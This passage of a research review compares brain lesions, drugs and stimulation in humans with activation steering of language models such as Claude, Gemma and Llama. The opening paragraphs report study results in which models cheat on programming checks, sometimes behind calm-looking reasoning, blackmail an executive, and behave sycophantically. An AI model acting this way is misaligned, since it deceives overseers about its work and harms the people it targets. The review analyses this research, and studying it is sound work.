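In another test, the researchers gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, such as an impossible time limit. The model could still pass the automatic checks by exploiting a quirk in them. "Desperate" steering increased this cheating, and "calm" steering reduced it.

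A separate project, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, found a similar effect in Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model from Google. On one prompt, the model blackmailed an executive about two-thirds of the time. Steering it along a direction from "calm" to "desperate" could raise or lower that rate, but the direction that best distinguished blackmail runs from other runs did not work for this purpose.

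None of these tests shows that a calm model cares more about the executive. Calm steering may just have reduced the influence of the deadline, just as a person who stops panicking may drop a bad plan without feeling more sympathy for its victim.

The effect of warmth is harder to judge. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "loving" vector became more active just before Claude answered a varied set of messages, including some where it went on to give unwelcome advice. Claude began by saying it was concerned when a user had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and it told another user, who was ignoring chest pains, that it had to be direct. Yet the researchers also list sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, among the behaviours that emotion vectors influence. A developer adding warmth would need to check whether the model still told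 the cryptocurrency investor about the risk.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) doubts that these patterns work like human emotions. Fear changes what a person attends to, how fast they decide and what they want, whereas Claude's vectors change its output without that wider reorganisation. The paper also notes that each vector is a fairly uniform pattern, while the brain activity that accompanies a human emotion varies widely. The criticism weakens the parallel with MDMA, but it doesn't affect the finding that steering changed what the model did.

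### When conduct changes and tone does not

In the programming tests, Anthropic's researchers made the model cheat more in two ways. Subtracting the "calm" vector also made the text frantic, with outbursts in capital letters and gleeful celebration when the checks passed. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so someone who saw only those answers would have had no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

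Borissova's volunteers reported more closeness but gave no more money, so researchers can't infer kinder conduct from warmer feelings. Developers likewise can't infer good conduct from a calm tone, since the steered Claude cheated more, sometimes without showing emotion. The comparison ends there, because nobody has yet steered Claude with "loving" and had it play a dictator game, which would be the closest match to the MDMA trials.

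Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to conceal the underlying pattern. It also suggests that developers could monitor the vectors and check a model's work more closely whenever "desperate" rises. But an alarm based on that vector alone would also go off whenever the model read a message from somebody in trouble. In the blackmail test, the vector first rose while the model was reading the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet, before it had written anything.

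## Brain lesions: does concern for others depend on one place?

MDMA acts throughout the brain, so its effects reveal little about which parts concern for others depends on. Brain damage is usually more local. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) do less for others, but they don't stop helping. People with damage to the amygdala have been unusually generous in some experiments and unusually selfish in others. In a small language model, researchers have found internal features that change how much the model gives away, but neither that work nor the lesion studies have found a place that stores a value.

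### What a lesion can show

Lesion studies test whether a region is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. Brain stimulation and activation steering mainly test for sufficiency, meaning that a change to a region alone alters the behaviour.

A part can pass both tests without containing the value behind the behaviour. A man's vocal cords, for example, don't contain his love for his wife, but paralysing them would stop him telling her that he loves her, and a device that moved them in the right way could make him say it to a stranger.

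It is hard to establish even that a region is necessary, because the rest of the brain reacts to the damage. Other regions may take over the damaged region's work, making it look unnecessary when it normally isn't. Damage can also change distant regions. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception* compared brain activity in five people with damage to part of the amygdala and 12 healthy people as they looked at threatening figures. The patients had less activity at the tip of the temporal lobe and more in the middle of the prefrontal cortex. If such patients treat others differently, the immediate cause could be in the prefrontal cortex.

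The effect of damage also depends on the age at which it occurs. A woman known as SM, whose amygdala damage began very early in life, could not recognise fear in photographs of faces, but patients who suffer similar damage later usually can. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, the amygdala may therefore be needed to learn what fear looks like but not to remember it. Similarly, a region might be needed to acquire concern for others but not to keep it.

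Suitable patients are also rare, and their damage seldom follows anatomical boundaries. Most earlier studies of vmPFC damage had fewer than ten patients.

### Working for someone else

In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) compared 25 patients who had damage to that region with 15 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. Most of the patients had suffered bleeding around the brain at least two years earlier.

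Helping usually costs money in economic games, so a person who gives less may care less about the other player or more about money. Lockwood and colleagues made helping require physical effort instead. Each participant first squeezed a handgrip as hard as possible. On each of 150 trials, they could rest for one credit or squeeze at 30 to 70% of their maximum for two to ten credits. The credits were worth real money, and went to the participant on half the trials and were supposed to go to a stranger on the other half. The participant had seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving round a door. The stranger was working with the researchers and would never know who had earned the money.

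The researchers described each person's choices with a model of effort discounting, meaning how much a reward loses its appeal when it takes effort to get. The version that fitted best has this form:

value of working = R − K × E²

R is the reward, E is the effort and K measures how strongly effort puts the person off. Because E is squared, each extra step of effort lowers the offer's value more than the last. For example, if an offer pays 8 credits for effort level 5 (60% of maximum force) and K is 0.2, working is worth 8 − 0.2 × 25 = 3, more than the 1 credit for resting. If K is 0.4, working is worth −2 and the person rests.

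Each person had one K for working for themselves and another for working for the stranger. A separate number, β, measured how consistently they chose the higher-value option, so the researchers could distinguish reluctance from carelessness. They found no sign that the patients with vmPFC damage chose less consistently than anyone else. The patients differed from the other participants mainly when somebody else would benefit.

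| Result for patients with vmPFC damage | Working for themselves | Working for the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Credits earned, compared with healthy people | 5% fewer (not significant) | 27% fewer |
| Credits earned, compared with patients damaged elsewhere | The same | 24% fewer |
| K, compared with patients damaged elsewhere | 1.02 times as high | 2.18 times as high |
| Attempts that reached the required force | 95% (healthy people: 98%) | 87% (healthy people: 97%) |

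The last row covers trials on which the patients had agreed to work. They sometimes chose to help the stranger but then didn't squeeze hard enough, which Lockwood and colleagues call "superficial prosociality". The same patients rarely failed when the money was for themselves, so weak hands can't explain it.

This is good evidence that the vmPFC contributes to helping, and the results from patients with damage elsewhere make it unlikely that brain injury in general explains the effect. But "necessary" in the title is too strong if it means that nobody can help without the region. Patients with vmPFC damage still earned the stranger about three quarters of what healthy people did. Many of their lesions were small, so the remaining vmPFC tissue may have been enough to support helping. Other regions may also support it.

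The damage also made patients less responsive to how hard the work was, whoever got the money. Healthy people accepted 92% of the easiest offers and 64% of the hardest, while the patients accepted 81% and 63%. The researchers did not preregister the study, and the experimenters knew which participants had brain damage. The p-values for the difference in willingness to help were about 0.03, so an independent replication would be valuable.

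### Medial and lateral damage

Lockwood and colleagues then looked for the parts of the vmPFC that mattered most. They divided the brain scans into tiny cubes and, for each cube that was damaged in at least five patients, compared those patients with the rest. This analysis covered 45 patients, including five whose damage lay too close to the vmPFC for the main comparison. Patients with damage near the midline of the brain, in areas 14 and 25, helped the stranger less than the others did and were more willing to work for themselves.

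A second analysis included only the 25 patients with vmPFC damage. Those with damage further to the side, in area 13, helped the stranger more than the others did and were less willing to work for themselves. The comparison was with other vmPFC patients, many of whom had become less helpful, so it doesn't show that lateral damage makes people kinder. The results would look much the same if people with lateral damage tended to have less damage near the midline.

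The researchers suggest that the two areas have different functions. In macaques, area 13 seems to represent which option is which, and in rodents the lateral part of this region tracks current goals while the medial part maps future states. These findings don't directly explain why losing area 13 would favour a stranger. Lockwood and colleagues don't claim a sharp dividing line, since the boundaries vary between people and the damage often crosses them. Still, if nearby parts of the vmPFC can affect helping in opposite directions, an average over the whole region could hide those effects.

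### Sympathy without a gift

Patients with vmPFC damage might help less because they don't notice that anybody needs help. Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018), in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, tested eight such patients, eight patients with damage elsewhere and eight healthy people. Before playing the ultimatum game, each participant overheard two supposed opponents talking over an intercom, both of them recordings of actors. One man chatted about playing cards and reading the newspaper, while the other talked about the anniversary of his son's death. Participants then decided how much of $10 to offer, 20 times with each man.

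All 16 people in the comparison groups offered more to the grieving father than to the other man, by $2 to $24 in total. Of the eight patients with vmPFC damage, four offered the father less, two about the same and two more. Yet seven of the eight understood the situation and later wrote that they felt sorry or sad for him, or something similar, with one describing "compassion for what he is experiencing".

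These patients may have felt less sympathy, rather than feeling it and failing to act on it. Writing that a bereaved man is sad requires only cognitive empathy, and they may have known what people usually say. On a five-point scale, the patients' ratings of their own empathy rose by 0.9 more for the grieving man than for the other man, compared with 2.0 and 1.8 in the two comparison groups. The difference was not significant, but eight people per group were too few to show that the groups felt the same.

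Another weakness of the design is that everybody heard the grieving man second, because there were so few patients. Perhaps healthy people become more generous as they play and vmPFC patients don't. Fear of refusal may also have influenced the offers.

Damage to a different region can also stop an appeal to empathy from increasing how much people give. *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* reports on two people with severe memory loss from damage to the hippocampus, a structure that supports memory. One gave $4 with or without a note meant to evoke empathy, and the other gave $6 both times. Healthy people gave $4.14 without the note and $5.71 with it. If damage to either of two regions can have this effect, then neither region alone is likely to contain concern for others.

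### Judging what is right

Patients with vmPFC damage also judge some moral dilemmas differently. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 imaginary scenarios to six such patients, 12 people with brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. All six had markedly reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life, according to interviews and their families' reports.

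The patients answered normally when a scenario involved no moral question, or when the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. They also agreed with everyone else that a parent should not abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. They differed on 13 dilemmas that set a horrible act against a greater good, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. Their odds of approving of the act were about five times those of either comparison group.

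The patients therefore still knew right from wrong. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that they relied on explicit rules because they lacked the usual emotional reaction. When a rule against harm conflicted with a rule in favour of saving lives, they more often chose to save lives. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that, in other experiments, such patients also judged actions mainly by their results and neglected intentions. For example, they may judge a failed attempt to hurt someone too leniently.

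Patients with vmPFC damage refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people do, and so lose money. If the damage simply removed emotion, they should accept these offers. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage weakens feelings such as compassion and guilt but also makes people short-tempered when provoked. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that the tasks also differ, since the games involve real money while the moral dilemmas ask only what someone ought to do.

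Damage to the hippocampus shifts moral judgement the other way. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to both hippocampi were less likely than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save several. They were also more emotionally aroused, as measured by sweat on their skin. It would be odd to call either group of patients more caring, since saving more people and refusing to hurt anyone can both show concern for others.

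### The amygdala

People with amygdala damage can still act generously, even though researchers have linked a small or underactive amygdala to psychopathy. SM, a patient with this damage, could not recognise fear in faces, but she gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger while living in poverty.

SM has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that can destroy the amygdala on both sides of the brain. In a group of patients in South Africa, the disease seems to have damaged only the basolateral part of the amygdala. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) asked five of these patients and 16 healthy people to each list eight people, ranging from the person they felt closest to (distance 1) to a stranger in the street (distance 100). The participants then decided how much money to share with each person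 on their list.

Everyone tended to give less to people who were less close to them, but the patients' gifts fell more steeply. The patients were still willing to share with the people closest to them, except for one woman, who gave little even to her closest friend. Differences in empathy, personality and the number of people they knew did not explain the result.

Earlier work on this disease had found the opposite. In *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues reported that patients made unusually large investments. Kalenscher writes in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* that such patients send more in the trust game even to partners who return nothing. In moral dilemmas, they also consistently refuse to sacrifice one person to save many.

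Kalenscher proposes that the basolateral amygdala helps people adjust their behaviour to the situation, and that without it they fall back on simple rules, such as trusting others, never harming anyone, or keeping the money unless the recipient is very close. This fits all three results, but only by supplying a different rule for each task. A better test would be to predict which rule the patients will use in a new game before they play it. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) studied two patients who had had the disease from birth and warned, in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, that it may not be a clean test of what the amygdala does.

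*Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that tested whether people with amygdala damage avoid empathy. It included 21 patients with damage to the amygdala on one side, 22 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 24 healthy people. On each of 40 trials, participants chose either to share the feelings of a child in a photograph or to describe the child's appearance. Patients with amygdala damage chose to share the feelings 43% of the time, compared with 39% for patients with damage elsewhere and 52% for healthy people, but the differences were not statistically significant. There was also no significant difference in a second task, which was about imagining another person's reaction to a picture.

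Scheffer and colleagues had predicted that the patients would choose empathy more often than others, as SM's behaviour suggested. The result counts against that prediction and against the idea that the patients were callous. But a sample of this size could reliably detect only fairly large differences, so modest ones in either direction remain possible. The undamaged amygdala on the other side may also have compensated. And choosing to imagine how a child feels is a much smaller sacrifice than giving away a coat.

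### Altruism features in Llama

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the 2,048 features they had selected by comparing generous and selfish prompts. The model gave away 46.4% on average when asked to divide $100 without being told what kind of decision maker it was. The word "generous" in the prompt raised this only to 49.1%, while "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%. So the features mostly reflect how the model changes when a prompt calls it selfish, and reflect much less of what makes it generous.

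To find out what else the features did, Zhang and colleagues recorded which ones were active on 180 questions from six standard tests. Three tests involved fairly direct judgements, such as whether a film review was positive. The other three, which included school mathematics, needed several steps of reasoning. They labelled 327 features that were relatively more active on the direct judgements "System 1", and 328 that were relatively more active on the reasoning "System 2". These names come from psychologists' distinction between intuitive and deliberate thought, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the model does not necessarily think in these two ways.

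They then used activation patching to set some features to their values from the selfish prompt while the model read the generous prompt. Patching the System 2 features cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Patching the System 1 features cut it by 1.0 point, and patching the same number of randomly chosen unclassified features cut it by 0.6. Patching in the opposite direction made the model give more under the selfish prompt.

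The System 2 features were most common in layers 21 to 26 and the System 1 features in layers 13 to 20. Changing the System 2 features had more effect, perhaps partly because later layers are closer to the answer, so this result isn't enough to conclude that generosity in Llama is a product of deliberation.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted features by the words each one made more likely. "Strategy" features promoted words such as "zero", "split" and "equal", while "sentiment" features promoted words such as "sad", "hate" and "fun". Patching the strategy features changed the gifts substantially, but patching the sentiment features hardly changed them. The experiment doesn't support the idea that Llama shares money because something like sympathy is active inside it. But strategy words are close to the answer itself. A feature that promotes "50" will affect how a model divides $100, whether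 or not the feature has anything to do with the other player.

The researchers then combined the System 1 and System 2 features into one steering vector and tried it in other games. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. Subtraction worked as expected here, but Sun and Zhang's results with another model suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be exact opposites. Adding the vector also raised contributions in the public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game.

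Zhang and colleagues ran a placebo test to check whether the vector made the model write larger numbers in general, which could explain all of these changes. They added the same vector while the model answered three short puzzles. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a lake in 8 days, and the model has to say when it covered half (the correct answer is 7). Steering made almost no difference to the answers, so the vector doesn't push up every number the model writes.

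The placebo test is useful but narrow. Each puzzle has one correct answer, and the vector may not change an answer the model gives with high confidence, even if it would easily change the size of a gift. In every game, the more generous or fairer choice was also a larger number, so the vector may simply make the model write larger numbers. Adding it also raised the smallest ultimatum offer the model would accept, which could reflect a stronger demand for fairness but hardly more generosity. Asking the model how much it would keep would separate generosity from a bias toward larger numbers, because greater generosity should produce a smaller number.

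Patching and steering show that changing these features is enough to change the model's choices, but not that the features are necessary for giving. To test that, researchers would have to ablate them and see whether the model still shared its money. Llama might still give by some other means, just as Lockwood's patients still helped the stranger despite their brain damage.

### A check from artificial aphasia

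*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) shows how easily a lesion in a language model can mislead. The researchers tried to imitate aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in effortful fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained a classifier on recordings of patients and healthy people retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They then switched off attention heads, the components that carry information between words, until the classifier classified a model's own version as the chosen type of aphasia.

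The researchers succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. But when a model had both kinds of lesion for the same story, the two typically shared about half their heads (a median of 54% of the smaller set), so the successes are weak evidence that grammar and meaning have separate parts. The specific disorder also rarely appeared outside the answer that the researchers had used to choose the heads. When they gave the damaged models other prompts, the models' language was worse in general, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia.

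Attempts to reverse the damage were just as unspecific. Removing the direction associated with a lesion stopped the aphasia-like speech in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the new answers were garbled. Removing a random direction stopped the aphasia-like speech in 50 or 51 cases, and without that comparison the researchers might have thought they had found a cure.

Zhang and colleagues' work does fairly well by these standards. They compared their features with random ones, which had little effect, and tested the vector in games they had not used to build it. In the aphasia study, too, steering vectors carried over to new prompts much better than lesions did. But Zhang and colleagues' games are all similar, since the model answers each with an amount of money, and three puzzles can't show what happened to the rest of the model's behaviour.

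### A value, or a part that choices pass through?

Carla would stop giving the beggar coins if they harmed him, because she values his welfare. A part of her brain that represented this value should influence many different actions, including giving him nothing when coins would harm him. None of the lesion studies tested for this. Lockwood's patients may have cared about the stranger as much as healthy people do but been unable to turn that concern into effort, or they may have cared less. Offering them a way to help that took no effort could distinguish these possibilities. If they helped as often as healthy people, the damage would seem to have affected the step from concern to effort.

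A similar test for Llama would make the gift something that could hurt the other player. A researcher could tell the model that the other player is recovering from a gambling addiction and has asked people not to send cash. If the vector increased concern for the other player, the steered model should send little or nothing. If it still sent half, the vector would have changed only how the model divides money.

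## Brain stimulation and serotonin: changing the weight given to others

A treatment might make people kinder by giving more weight to the concern they already have for others. Researchers have tried this with drugs and with weak electrical currents applied to the brain. In the best-controlled stimulation experiments, the currents had a very small effect. The antidepressant citalopram made people demand much more money to hurt a stranger, but also to be hurt themselves. In language models, steering has mostly shifted the amount given to another player between nothing and half, which could happen without any change in the weight the model gives that player.

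### How a weight turns into choices

Suppose a person judges each division of money by this formula:

value = (1 − w) × own + w × other

Here w is the weight a person puts on their partner's payoff. Someone with a w of 0 ignores the partner, and someone with a w of 0.5 counts both payoffs equally. Suppose the generous option gives the person £10 and the partner £30, while the selfish option gives the person £14 and the partner £18. The generous option is worth 10 + 20w to the person and the selfish one 14 + 4w, so the person chooses the generous option only if w is above 0.25.

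In this choice, the chooser gives up £4 to bring the partner £12, so the threshold for w is 4 ÷ (4 + 12), or 0.25. Raising w from 0.24 to 0.26 would reverse the choice, but raising it from 0.13 to 0.15 would not. The threshold varies with how much the chooser gives up relative to what the partner gains, so a small rise in w changes only those choices whose thresholds lie between its old and new values.

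Real people are less consistent, so researchers turn the difference in value into a probability:

P(generous) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λD))

D is the value of the generous option minus the value of the selfish one. Like β in Lockwood's experiment, λ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In the example, D is 16w − 4. With a λ of 1, a person picks the generous option 13% of the time if their w is 0.13 and 17% of the time if it is 0.15.

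Carelessness can produce the same increase. If w stays at 0.13 and λ falls to 0.83, the person also picks the generous option 17% of the time. The two changes have opposite effects when generosity requires a smaller sacrifice. Between (13, 30) and (14, 18), a person with the original w and λ picks the generous option 67% of the time. Raising w to 0.15 increases this to 72%, whereas lowering λ to 0.83 reduces it to 64%. Researchers therefore need many choices, with sacrifices of different sizes, before they can say that an intervention increased concern.

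### Synchronising two areas of the brain

Hu and colleagues used this formula to study the effect of brain stimulation. Hu and Ruff had earlier helped record the brain rhythms of people dividing money. In more generous people, fast rhythms over a frontal area were more closely synchronized with rhythms over a parietal area further back. The frontal area seemed to track the partner's interests, and the parietal area seemed to build up evidence for a choice. Synchrony was linked to generosity mainly when the chooser had less than the partner. This was only a correlation, so the new experiment tried to increase the synchrony.

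The team placed a small group of electrodes over each area and passed alternating current through both, with the peaks of the two currents aligned. The main condition used 72 cycles per second, in the gamma range. One control used 12 cycles per second, an alpha rhythm, to check whether any aligned current would have the same effect. The other control was a sham, with current for only two seconds in every 27. A numbing cream on the scalp helped disguise the difference. Every participant received all three conditions in short alternating blocks, without knowing which was which.

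The analysis covered 44 students in Zurich. Each made 540 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner, with 2.5 seconds for each choice. Both options left the chooser with less than the partner in some choices and with more in others. Hu and colleagues analysed the roughly 312 choices in which helping the partner cost the chooser money.

| Result | Gamma | Sham | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
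| Altruistic choices overall | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| Altruistic choices when the chooser had less | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Altruistic choices when the chooser had more | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Estimated weight on the partner (w) | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The effect is tiny, although Hu and colleagues write that stimulation can "substantially" enhance altruism. Each person made about 104 of these choices under each kind of stimulation, and gamma led to about one more altruistic choice than sham and two more than alpha. The weight on the partner averaged 0.10 when the chooser had less than the partner and 0.18 when the chooser had more, a difference four times as large as the effect of the current.

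The statistical evidence is also weak. The p-values for gamma were 0.032 against alpha and 0.028 against sham, both from one-sided tests. One-sided tests are defensible because the team had predicted the direction, but two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.06. Both 95% confidence intervals just include zero.

According to the paper's abstract, altruism increased specifically when the chooser had less. The results in the table lean in that direction, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect did not differ significantly between the two situations. The effect may therefore be the same size in both, even if it is significant in only one.

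To find what had changed, the team compared three versions of the formula. In the first, only w could vary between conditions. The second also let λ vary, and the third added a concern for the total amount of money. The first fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters, which is evidence against carelessness as the explanation. The stimulation's overall effect on w had a p-value of 0.013. But none of the versions allowed for a constant push towards the generous option regardless of the sums involved. If gamma stimulation produced such a push, it would probably have appeared as a larger w in the first version.

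Nobody recorded brain activity during the stimulation, so it is also uncertain whether the rhythms synchronised as the team intended. The experiment had no condition with gamma currents out of step, because the two electric fields might then have overlapped. Without that comparison, gamma stimulation of each area separately might have worked just as well. In a computer simulation, the field in the vmPFC was around a tenth as strong as the field under the main electrodes. If the stimulation increased altruism, it probably did not act directly on the vmPFC, the region whose damage made Lockwood's patients less helpful.

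### Earlier work on fairness, honesty and giving

Earlier experiments mostly stimulated one region at a time. In 2006, Daria Knoch, Ernst Fehr and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, while people played the ultimatum game. Responders accepted unfair offers more often but still judged them unfair. The pulses seem to have weakened the link between judging an offer unfair and giving up money to reject it.

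In 2013, Ruff, Giuseppe Ugazio and Fehr passed direct current through nearby tissue while people decided how much to give a partner. Current meant to raise activity made people give more when the partner could punish them but less when the partner could not. The opposite polarity reversed both effects. If the current had changed how much weight people gave to the partner, both kinds of gift should have moved in the same direction. The region may instead help people respond to the threat of punishment.

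Michel Maréchal, Ruff and colleagues reported in 2017 that direct current over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reduced cheating when participants rolled a die in private and could earn more by lying about the result. A second experiment found no reduction when the money went to someone else. These results fit a change in how people handle a conflict between honesty and their own gain better than a general increase in honesty.

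Stimulating the parietal side has also had mixed effects. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which stimulating the temporoparietal junction, an area associated with taking another person's perspective, either increased or decreased giving. Some found an increase only when the giver was better off than the recipient, which is where gamma stimulation had the least effect. In another experiment, stimulating this area at a slower rhythm made people more averse to inequality, while stimulating the right lateral prefrontal cortex at the same rhythm made them more willing to choose unequal divisions, especially when they had less than the other person.

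Together these experiments make it likely that stimulation can alter social choices. But they used different sites, currents and games, so they do not replicate one another. Hu's experiment would be more convincing if another laboratory repeated it with more people and a two-sided test.

### The price of another person's pain

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, measured how much people care about a stranger's pain by how much money they would give up to prevent it. The researchers first adjusted electric shocks to be mildly painful for each volunteer. The volunteer then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The money always went to the volunteer, but the shocks went to the volunteer in half the choices and to an anonymous person in another room in the other half.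 The researchers carried out one of the choices at the end.

Someone who accepts ten extra shocks for £5 but not for £4 has a minimum price of between 40p and 50p per shock. People on placebo wanted about 10p more per shock to hurt the stranger than to be hurt themselves. Crockett and colleagues call this preference hyperaltruism.

In the first of two double-blind trials, 43 people took a single 30 mg dose of citalopram and 46 took a placebo. Citalopram makes serotonin act for longer between nerve cells. It raised the price of a shock to the stranger from 44p to 73p. Someone offered 50p per shock would accept at the first price and refuse at the second. Over the whole task, people on citalopram gave the stranger an average of 35 fewer shocks. This effect is far larger than that of gamma stimulation on gifts, although the tasks are too different to compare exactly.

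Citalopram also raised the price volunteers put on a shock to themselves, from 35p to 60p. They priced a stranger's shock 26% above their own on placebo and 22% above it on citalopram, a difference that was far from significant. So the drug made people more reluctant to cause pain without making them put others further ahead of themselves. Whether that counts as a moral improvement depends on the aim. It helps if the aim is for fewer strangers to get hurt, but it does little to correct selfishness, because people weighed others' pain against their own almost as before.

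The two prices compare pain with money, so they would also rise if people cared less about money. If citalopram had reduced the appeal of money by 40%, both prices would have risen by about two thirds, which is close to what happened. Crockett and colleagues also found that people on citalopram sped up less when one option was clearly better, and they link such speeding up to the motivating effect of rewards. An experiment could leave out money and ask people to choose between, say, ten shocks for themselves and twelve for the stranger. If citalopram changed only the appeal of money, or changed the aversion to everyone's pain equally, these choices should stay the same.

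The trial does rule out several other explanations. Citalopram did not change how strong a shock had to be before it hurt. It did not simply make people slower to act on impulse, because they had to press a key to increase the shocks in half the choices and to reduce them in the other half. Participants could not tell which treatment they had received. Those on citalopram felt slightly more feeble and troubled. When the researchers allowed for this, the effects on both prices remained but were only just significant (p-values of 0.047 and 0.049).

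A general aversion to harm fits other findings on serotonin that don't specifically involve other people. According to *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, rats with very little serotonin in their brains become insensitive to punishment. In people, a modest reduction in serotonin removes the normal hesitation when an action may lead to something unpleasant.

In the second trial, 43 people took 150 mg of levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and 43 took a placebo. People on levodopa gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the task, and no longer required significantly more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. This is closer to a selfish change in the relative weight of self and other, but the evidence is weaker. The p-value was 0.040, and a direct test of whether the two drugs differed in this respect was not significant (p = 0.15).

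Even if the levodopa result is real, the drug may have changed a belief, making people more certain of how the shocks feel to others without making them care any less. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people demand more money for hurting a stranger than for being hurt themselves because they don't know how badly the shocks will hurt the stranger, and prefer to err on the side of caution. In support of this, the people who favoured the stranger most also took longer over decisions that affected the stranger, and levodopa reduced the delay.

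Both trials tested one dose in healthy young adults. Crockett and colleagues warn that the drugs probably have different effects in patients.

### Does steering change a weight?

A weight estimated from choices summarizes those choices and need not correspond to any single quantity inside the brain or model that made them. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* (Ruff, 2026) reports that one kind of choice model fitted both moral and perceptual decisions about the same images, although the brain activity behind the two was quite different. For a language model, then, the first step is to test whether steering changes its choices as a larger weight would.

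Ma (2025), in *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*, steered the small Llama model that Zhang and colleagues also used. Each prompt gave the model a character with an age and a gender, and asked it to divide money in a dictator game. Some prompts said the character would meet the recipient afterwards, which more than doubled the odds of a gift. Of 1,000 unsteered trials, Ma kept the 571 in which the model worked out the final payoffs correctly. The model gave half the money in 371 of these and nothing in the other 200.

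Ma then subtracted the average activations for giving nothing from the average for giving half. The result, called the decision vector, might reflect concern for the recipient, or only that the model is about to write "10" rather than "0".

To change how much the character's gender affected giving, Ma built a vector for the difference between female and male characters, removed its overlap with the vectors for the other variables, and added only the part that lay along the decision vector. This last step removes everything specific to gender. Suppose a model has two activations, and the decision vector is (2, 0), the gender vector is (0.1, 3) and the age vector is (−0.2, 1). The part along the decision vector is (0.1, 0) for gender and (−0.2, 0) for age. Both are multiples of the decision vector, so adding either can only push the model towards or away from giving half.

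Ma tried 61 steering strengths at each of 31 layers and ran 1,000 trials for each of the 1,891 combinations. In 320 combinations, the character's gender had a significant effect on giving. Female characters gave more in 315 of these, including many in which Ma had steered away from "female". Steering strength barely correlated with the size of the effect (below 0.05 in either direction). Ma concludes that the model's internal representations interact in complex ways that the method doesn't fully capture.

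A simpler explanation is that the steering had no effect. Without steering, female characters had slightly higher odds of giving, with a coefficient of 0.21 and a wide margin of error. If the true coefficient were 0.18 and steering did nothing, about 17% of the combinations would still show a significant result in favour of female characters by chance, and almost none would show the reverse. Ma's results were very close to this. The number of trials with correct payoffs also varied between combinations by about as much as would be expected by chance. Ma's gender vector had only a very small overlap with the decision vector, so the additions were probably too small to matter. Ma suggests that researchers could pick whichever combination gives the effect they want, but that effect would probably not reappear on a second run.

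### Concern for others or a habit of splitting evenly

Other teams have clearly changed how much models give, but often only between nothing and half. Adding Zhang and colleagues' vector moved gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. About a third of their strategy features promoted words related to fairness, and the rest promoted words related to self-interest.

The simple formula cannot explain an even split. Suppose a model divides $100 and values the result as (1 − w) × own + w × other. Each extra dollar it gives changes the value by 2w − 1, no matter how much it has already given. The model should therefore keep everything if w is below 0.5 and give everything away if w is above 0.5. A model that reliably gives half must be following some other rule, such as avoiding inequality or repeating a familiar answer.

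Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested the idea that models avoid inequality. They gave dictator games to ten open models and found that most offered about half, though Google's Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing. For offers up to half, they used this formula:

value = (1 − p) − a × (1 − 2p)

Here p is the share offered and a is the strength of the aversion to keeping the larger share. If a is below 0.5, the best offer is zero. If a is above 0.5, an offer's value rises until p reaches one half, then falls because of a separate penalty. Every a above 0.5 predicts the same offer, so an even split reveals little about the size of a. Cook and colleagues say that the formula is flexible enough to fit essentially any behaviour in this game.

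Some of Cook and colleagues' results look more like models repeating a familiar answer. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. That reason makes sense in an ultimatum game, but in this game the model kept everything if the other player refused. When the researchers disguised the task as a currency trade with the same payoffs, offers moved towards zero. A model might have recognised the original game and given the textbook answer. But people might also give less to an institutional buyer than to another player, so the disguise may have changed how much the recipient seemed to deserve.

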